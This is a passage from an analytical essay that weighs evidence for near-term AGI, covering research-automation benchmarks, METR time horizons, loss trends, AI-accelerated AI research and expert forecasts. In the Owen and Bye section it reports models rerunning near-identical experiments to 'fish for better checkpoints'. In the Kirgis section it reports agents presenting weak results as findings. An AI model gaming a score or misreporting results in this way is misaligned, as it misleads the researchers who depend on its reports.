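The most favourable is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which was designed to measure judgement about experiments separately from programming. A "researcher", either a person or a model, decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments for every researcher. The eight tasks included curating training data, and each attempt was allowed up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and took the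 best human attempt on each task as the standard.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. So it probably got more out of limited computing than the best expert did, though how much more is uncertain.

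A second measure compares final results, regardless of how much computing they took. On this measure, models have doubled their performance every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, whereas the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Leading models are quickly becoming more efficient in their use of experiments, but the quality of their final results is improving more slowly.

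In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of computing each to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models then reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance, the same trick as publishing the best of ten versions. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably read about SDPO during training did better but still fell short of the original result, so implementing an idea was difficult as well as thinking of one.

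This is a high standard, because SDPO is a published success chosen from a field where many ideas fail. Most human researchers would probably not match it in one attempt either. Owen and Bye show that models could not reliably produce such a success on demand, but they do not show that the models were worse than a typical researcher. Owen and Bye also tested only one invention.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research questions with no score to improve. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 worth of model use to answer each. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

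The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents tested sensible hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half of their budgets. Automated reviews pointed out many of the faults, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second attempt at one of the questions, with a different model and software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

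The graders knew a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But such bias would not explain why the agents ignored the page limit or stopped with time and money left. The stronger reservation is that there were only two papers and the models were older than Opus 5.5.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problem, the score and quick feedback, and they say they designed the tasks to be easy to verify. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

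Figures from inside the companies are also mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI concludes that people remain central to the work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports an estimate by the evaluator METR that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025 (with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because of AI doing research. Agents can therefore be very useful in a laboratory even if they can't run a project alone.

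### Lasting memory, whole jobs and household robots

Erden objected that networks cannot keep learning without damaging what they know. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem because a model can learn a game through notes and stored reasoning while its weights stay fixed. After the game, what it learned is lost unless someone saves that material or trains the model on it.

Changing the weights is riskier. TRACE, a 2023 paper that introduced a benchmark for continual learning, reports that a version of Llama 2 fell from 28.8% to 2% on school mathematics problems after training on a series of new tasks. But the damage depends on the training method. In 2025 Idan Shenfeld and two colleagues at MIT found that reinforcement learning harmed old skills much less than training on correct examples did, even when both taught the new task equally well. They traced the difference to how far training had moved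 the model from its original behaviour. Both methods maximise an objective, so maximising one does not have to cause as much forgetting as TRACE measured. Both experiments, however, involved far less new experience than a person gets in a working lifetime.

Whole jobs are harder for models than the separate tasks within them. On OpenAI's GDPval, a test from the autumn of 2025 that uses self-contained assignments from many professions, experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's in nearly half of the comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, a test from the same autumn that uses complete freelance projects such as designing a game or an architectural plan, the best agent produced acceptable work in only 2.5% of cases.

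Models have improved a great deal since then. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and every attempt independent, the success rate per attempt would be about 91%, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. A job made up of twenty such questions would come out entirely right only 15% of the time if nobody corrected mistakes along the way. The true figure could be higher or lower, because some questions are easy and the model nearly always fails others. But small error rates do add up over a long job unless the worker notices and repairs mistakes.

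Robots are further behind. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it did not do so reliably. At the end of that year, the winner of a contest of 50 simulated household chores earned 26% of the available credit. Brooks was still unimpressed with home robots in the summer of 2026. This lag matters mainly for definitions of human-level AI that include physical work.

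### Tasks that come with a checker

The premise that function maximisation has not approached human-level intelligence is therefore false for mathematics and abstract puzzles, but still true for housework and, on the little evidence available, for running an open-ended research project. Lipton drew roughly this division in 2016, between tasks with an undisputed score and tasks without one.

A reliable checker supplies the reward for reinforcement learning during training, and afterwards it allows a model to make many attempts and keep the one that works. If each attempt at a proof independently has a 1% chance of being right, at least one of 500 attempts will be right with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and Lean will identify it.

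Now suppose the judge is a reviewer who passes every correct answer but also 2% of the wrong ones. Of the 500 attempts, about 5 are right and 495 wrong, so the reviewer passes the 5 right answers and about 10 wrong ones. Two-thirds of the accepted answers are wrong, although the reviewer seldom makes a mistake. More attempts would not improve the proportion. This is why the misleading write-ups that Owen and Bye found are a serious weakness in a research assistant.

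Having a way to check results helps, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Language models converse well, although nobody can write down a formula for good conversation. Owen and Bye's task had a clear score, but the models failed at it. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, although programmers can test such code.

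Part of the pattern may also come from how people measure success. A computer can score thousands of proofs, while grading one research paper properly takes an expert days. Successes on checkable tasks are therefore much better documented than successes or failures on other tasks.

A sceptic would see the pattern as a reason to expect a delay. Doctors, managers and scientists do much work whose quality becomes clear only after years, if at all. If models need a quick and reliable score to get good at a task, they could surpass every mathematician and still be far from able to do every intellectual task a human can.

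An optimist can answer that function maximisation works when it has a usable score, and that people can create more scores like this. Mathematics is the best example. Checking a long proof used to take expert referees months or years, and computers can now do much of that work using Lean. Programmers also created usable scores when they began to write automatic tests. It is harder to see how anyone would create one for a medical treatment whose effects take ten years to appear, or for the choice of a research question.

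Both readings fit the present evidence, because they agree that the method works, but unevenly. They differ on whether skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks. The rise in OpenAI's success rates on longer research tasks suggests that some do, but those tasks include plenty of work that a computer can check. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models. A paper that the original authors accepted would be better evidence that skills carry over than another perfect benchmark score, because no one could have trained the model on a formula for their judgement.

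## Whether recent progress can be extrapolated to AGI

The argument from decades of function maximisation ends with a warning against extrapolating to AGI. Forecasters who expect AGI soon extrapolate from the last few years of language models rather than the whole history of the method. Their best-known trend is in the length of tasks that models can complete, and comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

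### Time horizons

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that took anywhere from a second to more than eight hours, and then had models attempt the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve that relates its success rate to the time people need:

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the success rate is 1/2 for any k, so the horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans, so a model may finish a 27-hour task in much less than 27 hours.

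In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Going from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes log₂(167 ÷ 27), or 2.6 doublings, which is about 9 months at 3.6 months each. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, or about 22 months, which would be the autumn of 2028. The table shows how these figures change with the assumed doubling time. The doubling time averaged seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

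| Doubling time | Months until a working month | Months until a working year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3.6 months | 9 | 22 |
| Returns to 7 months | 18 | 43 |
| Starts at 3.6 months, then each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 9 | 17 |
| Starts at 3.6 months, then each doubling takes 20% longer than the last | 11 | 38 |
| Starts at 3.6 months, then each doubling takes 50% longer than the last | 14 | 82 |

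Even in the last row, the horizon reaches a working year in less than seven years. Disputing the exact rate therefore does little to help a sceptic's case. A sceptic has to show that progress will nearly stop, or that a long horizon is a poor sign of general intelligence.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks thought to take at least eight hours, and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human times would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equal to about four months of progress. The doubling time could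 still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, which remains untested.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes, so some of the rapid growth up to early 2025 came from this easier range. The growth since then, from one hour to 27, was all above that range and amounts to nearly five doublings in twenty months, though METR changed its tasks in between.

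### Half the time, on tidy tasks

Marcus, who published a list of deep learning's limits in 2018, objected to the fuss over an earlier version of the chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argues that 50% success is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that reliability has always been the main problem with these models.

If k is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours, the formula implies that the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, 95% of the time on tasks of 85 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes. If the curve keeps its shape, all these lengths double whenever the horizon does, so requiring a higher success rate would delay milestones without slowing the trend. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would delay any milestone by two doublings, or about 7 months, and requiring 99% would delay it by about two years.

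The objection is more serious if reliability improves more slowly than the horizon, and there is some evidence that it does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, uses the companies' internal figures. Agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Benchmark projections were 33 to 41 times greater. Steady doubling would close such a gap in about a year and a half, but Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than projected between June and October 2026.

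OpenAI's results on longer tasks look better. In October, its agents succeeded on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, whereas in March they had succeeded on 23% of tasks of two to four hours. At that modest success rate, the length of task they could complete more than doubled in seven months. So agents seem to be improving quickly at hard tasks while failing a persistent share of easy ones, which is a problem for unsupervised work.

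METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the differences Kwa and colleagues listed themselves. A computer can score every task, which limits how open-ended they can be. None involves working with or against other agents, few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and very few carry a penalty for a single mistake.

METR's November update added some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so these weaknesses may not last. But Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was mainly in programming and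 mathematics, and warns that work that can't be easily checked may not have sped up in the same way.

Neither 9 months nor 22 months is an estimate of when AGI will arrive. A model with a horizon of one working year would have an even chance of finishing a well-defined software project that takes a person a year. Nobody knows what horizon would correspond to doing every intellectual task a human can, and a model could reach a one-year horizon while remaining poor at deciding which projects are worth a year of work.

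### The loss is falling faster

The other trend is in the objective function itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the next-token loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a part of OpenAI's own code that it keeps out of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. The loss is a negative logarithm, so 0.99 means the model typically gave the true next token a probability of e^−0.99, or 37%, and 0.76 means 47%.

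*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February, seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) presents the figures as evidence against the common view that next-word training had stopped producing gains. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that Anthropic's loss has been falling too.

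Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69 at the new rate and more than three years at the old one. He says he does not know what the new abilities will be, and that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at earlier values. OpenAI also does not know how close the loss is to its floor. The trend can therefore be used to predict the next model's loss, but not when a model will be generally intelligent.

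Part of the graph's shape could also come from how OpenAI made the measurements. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which could hide some progress around 2024. A passage with a total loss of 900 has a loss of 0.90 per token if it is divided into 1,000 tokens and 1.00 if it is divided into 900, though the model predicts it equally well. This change would not explain a rapid fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokens again.

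### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI systems accelerate the research that produces their successors, extrapolating current trends may underestimate future progress. Google DeepMind looked for this effect, and a heading in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development.

iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) gives the figures. DeepMind tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards. That is about 30% faster, but with only a few months of data the difference could be chance. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, yet about 88% of changes still needed work from a person. People also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and diagnosed training problems.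 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

The report is evidence against a sudden takeoff in progress, but it gives little support to the view that progress will stall. The index kept rising at its old rate, as extrapolation would predict. A few months of noisy data also cannot rule out a modest speed-up.

Google's executives were more excited. The week the October report appeared, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to make the next Gemini. At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improvement with the recent leap in the models' abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google had released several new models since the report, so things may have changed. But Kavukcuoglu was speaking to a newspaper about a race that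 Google wants to win, whereas the report gives numbers.

METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which is evidence for human-level AI arriving soon. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the increase was 1.9-fold on Anthropic's own index of abilities, and that METR was confident after an 11-week investigation that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive.

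Twelvefold productivity and 1.9-fold progress are compatible. Suppose AI makes half of the work of developing a model 12 times as fast and leaves the other half, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged. The work then takes 1/2 + 1/24, or 54%, of the original time, a speed-up of 1.85. However fast the first half became, the overall speed-up could not exceed 2. This example illustrates the effect of a bottleneck, but METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks and would presumably reject such a low limit.

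Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the evidence METR saw could often be interpreted in several plausible ways. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

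Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report put AGI in the 2050s, now takes the possibility of compounding seriously. According to the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a "naive" extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year. But if the time horizon first doubled in 3.6 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. No real process does that, so growth must fall below this curve at some point, and the data so far can't show when.

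### Money, chips, electricity and text

Progress has depended on inputs that cannot keep growing at their recent rates. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, while the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, the share of the world's AI chips needed for the largest training run doubles every year. If that share were 5% today, it would reach 100% in a little over four years. Growth in training compute will therefore have to slow within several years unless chip production grows faster.

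Money sets a similar limit. Mathur puts Alphabet's spending on AI infrastructure and related projects at around $205 billion in 2026. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass $3 trillion in 2029, more than any company's annual revenue to date. Cheaper chips would allow computing power to grow faster than spending, but not indefinitely. Using the models is also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and the tenth who used the most each used at least $23,000 worth.

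Epoch AI examined these limits in 2024 and judged that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity the tightest constraint. That is 400 times the size of Grok 4's training run. Growth could therefore continue for several more years, a large part of the ten years at issue.

Text may run short sooner. In another 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, and at that ratio 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion weights. Training it would take 6 × (1.5 × 10¹³) × (3 × 10¹⁴), or about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, developers would reach that amount around the start of 2028. They can then reuse text, train on images and video, or have models generate data. With reinforcement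 learning on checkable problems, models can also learn from their own attempts. A shortage of text would therefore matter most for tasks where answers can't be checked and human writing is the main source of examples.

These limits make the lower rows of the table above, where each doubling takes longer than the last, more likely than the row with a constant pace. None of them implies that progress will stop suddenly. The difference between 22 and 82 months is large for someone planning a career, but small compared with the centuries that Brooks allows for.

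### Whether this is still the same technique

Optimists extrapolate from a record that covers several inventions. The earliest model on METR's chart is GPT-2, from 2019, which only predicted the next word. Since 2024 the leading models have also learned to reason at length before they answer.

Longer reasoning helps because a transformer does roughly the same amount of computing for every token it writes. Writing 5,000 tokens of reasoning therefore gives it about a thousand times as much computing as a five-token answer, and lets it record intermediate results. Next-word prediction alone taught models to reason this way only moderately well, because most published text leaves out the false starts and checks that lead to an answer.

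Reinforcement learning improves the reasoning. In a common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and a program checks each answer. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. Training then raises the probability of each right attempt in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and lowers that of each wrong one in proportion to 0.25. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need a constant supply of problems that the model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

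Pachocki describes pretraining as the process that creates a model's abilities, and prompting and reinforcement learning as ways to draw them out. But he concedes that written reasoning drastically increases ability without lowering the loss at all. Mowshowitz notes that, on OpenAI's own graph, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and from training done after pretraining.

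That supports people who said bigger next-word predictors would not be enough. Marcus also claims some vindication, because he thinks much of the recent improvement came from symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check a model's code. He has a point about the tools, but models had to learn to use them by maximising a reward.

The development of reasoning models gives much less support to the idea of a long wait. Researchers showed in early 2022 that asking a language model to write out its steps improved its answers, and OpenAI released a model trained to reason in September 2024. The gap was under three years, whereas Brooks allows ten to twenty between an idea and a solid demonstration. One could start counting earlier, since reinforcement learning is decades old, but that would mean the missing ingredient was already available.

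The original argument is in trouble whether "the same techniques" is defined broadly or narrowly. If the phrase covers anything that maximises an objective function, then today's models belong to the record, which therefore includes many recent successes. If it means something narrower, such as plain next-word prediction, then reasoning models are a new technique with about two years of history, and the failures of earlier decades are weak evidence about them. A sceptic cannot use the broad definition to lengthen the record and then the narrow one to exclude recent results.

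A smooth trend that spans several inventions reflects the whole field's output. Optimists who extrapolate it are assuming that researchers, or their models, will keep finding improvements as valuable as reasoning was. Such improvements have kept coming for seven years, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee more.

### What forecasters expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a panel report published in March 2025. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about scaling alone and included no date, so someone could agree with the majority and still expect new ideas to produce AGI within five years. The survey also came before most of the progress in mathematics and long tasks.

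Experts' forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are sensitive to the wording of the question. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, their combined forecast gave an even chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the similar-sounding question of when machines could fully automate every occupation, the even-chance date was 2116. The first date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

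People inside the leading companies expect much faster progress. iXBT describes an October 2026 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, in which specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected fully fledged self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months unless governments intervened. These specialists know the unreleased models better than anyone else, but they also chose to work at these companies, often because they already believed AGI was near.

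Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is the speed of progress in mathematics. Pachocki reasons similarly. His colleagues watched a single model settle one long-standing question after another, and he thinks a comparable run of discoveries about pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

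The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Patel published two weeks later. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, he had explained why he expected a slow transition. He argued that machines master some skills that people find hard, such as mathematics, long before others that people find easy, and that the remaining skills may take much more computing and data to learn. AI research also needs experiments on large computers, so the supply of chips would limit even a large number of capable artificial researchers.

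The disagreement between Erdil and Patel depends largely on whether AI research resembles mathematics. A proof needs little beyond thought and a checker, whereas a new training method has to be tested in expensive runs. Pachocki himself acknowledges that his field relies more on experimentation. The models have done poorly at inventing a training method and at writing research papers, which favours Erdil for now, but they are becoming more efficient with experiments, which favours Patel.

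Even Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029, which is far from negligible. Baumann's estimate for the whole decade after 2018 was at most 1–2%.
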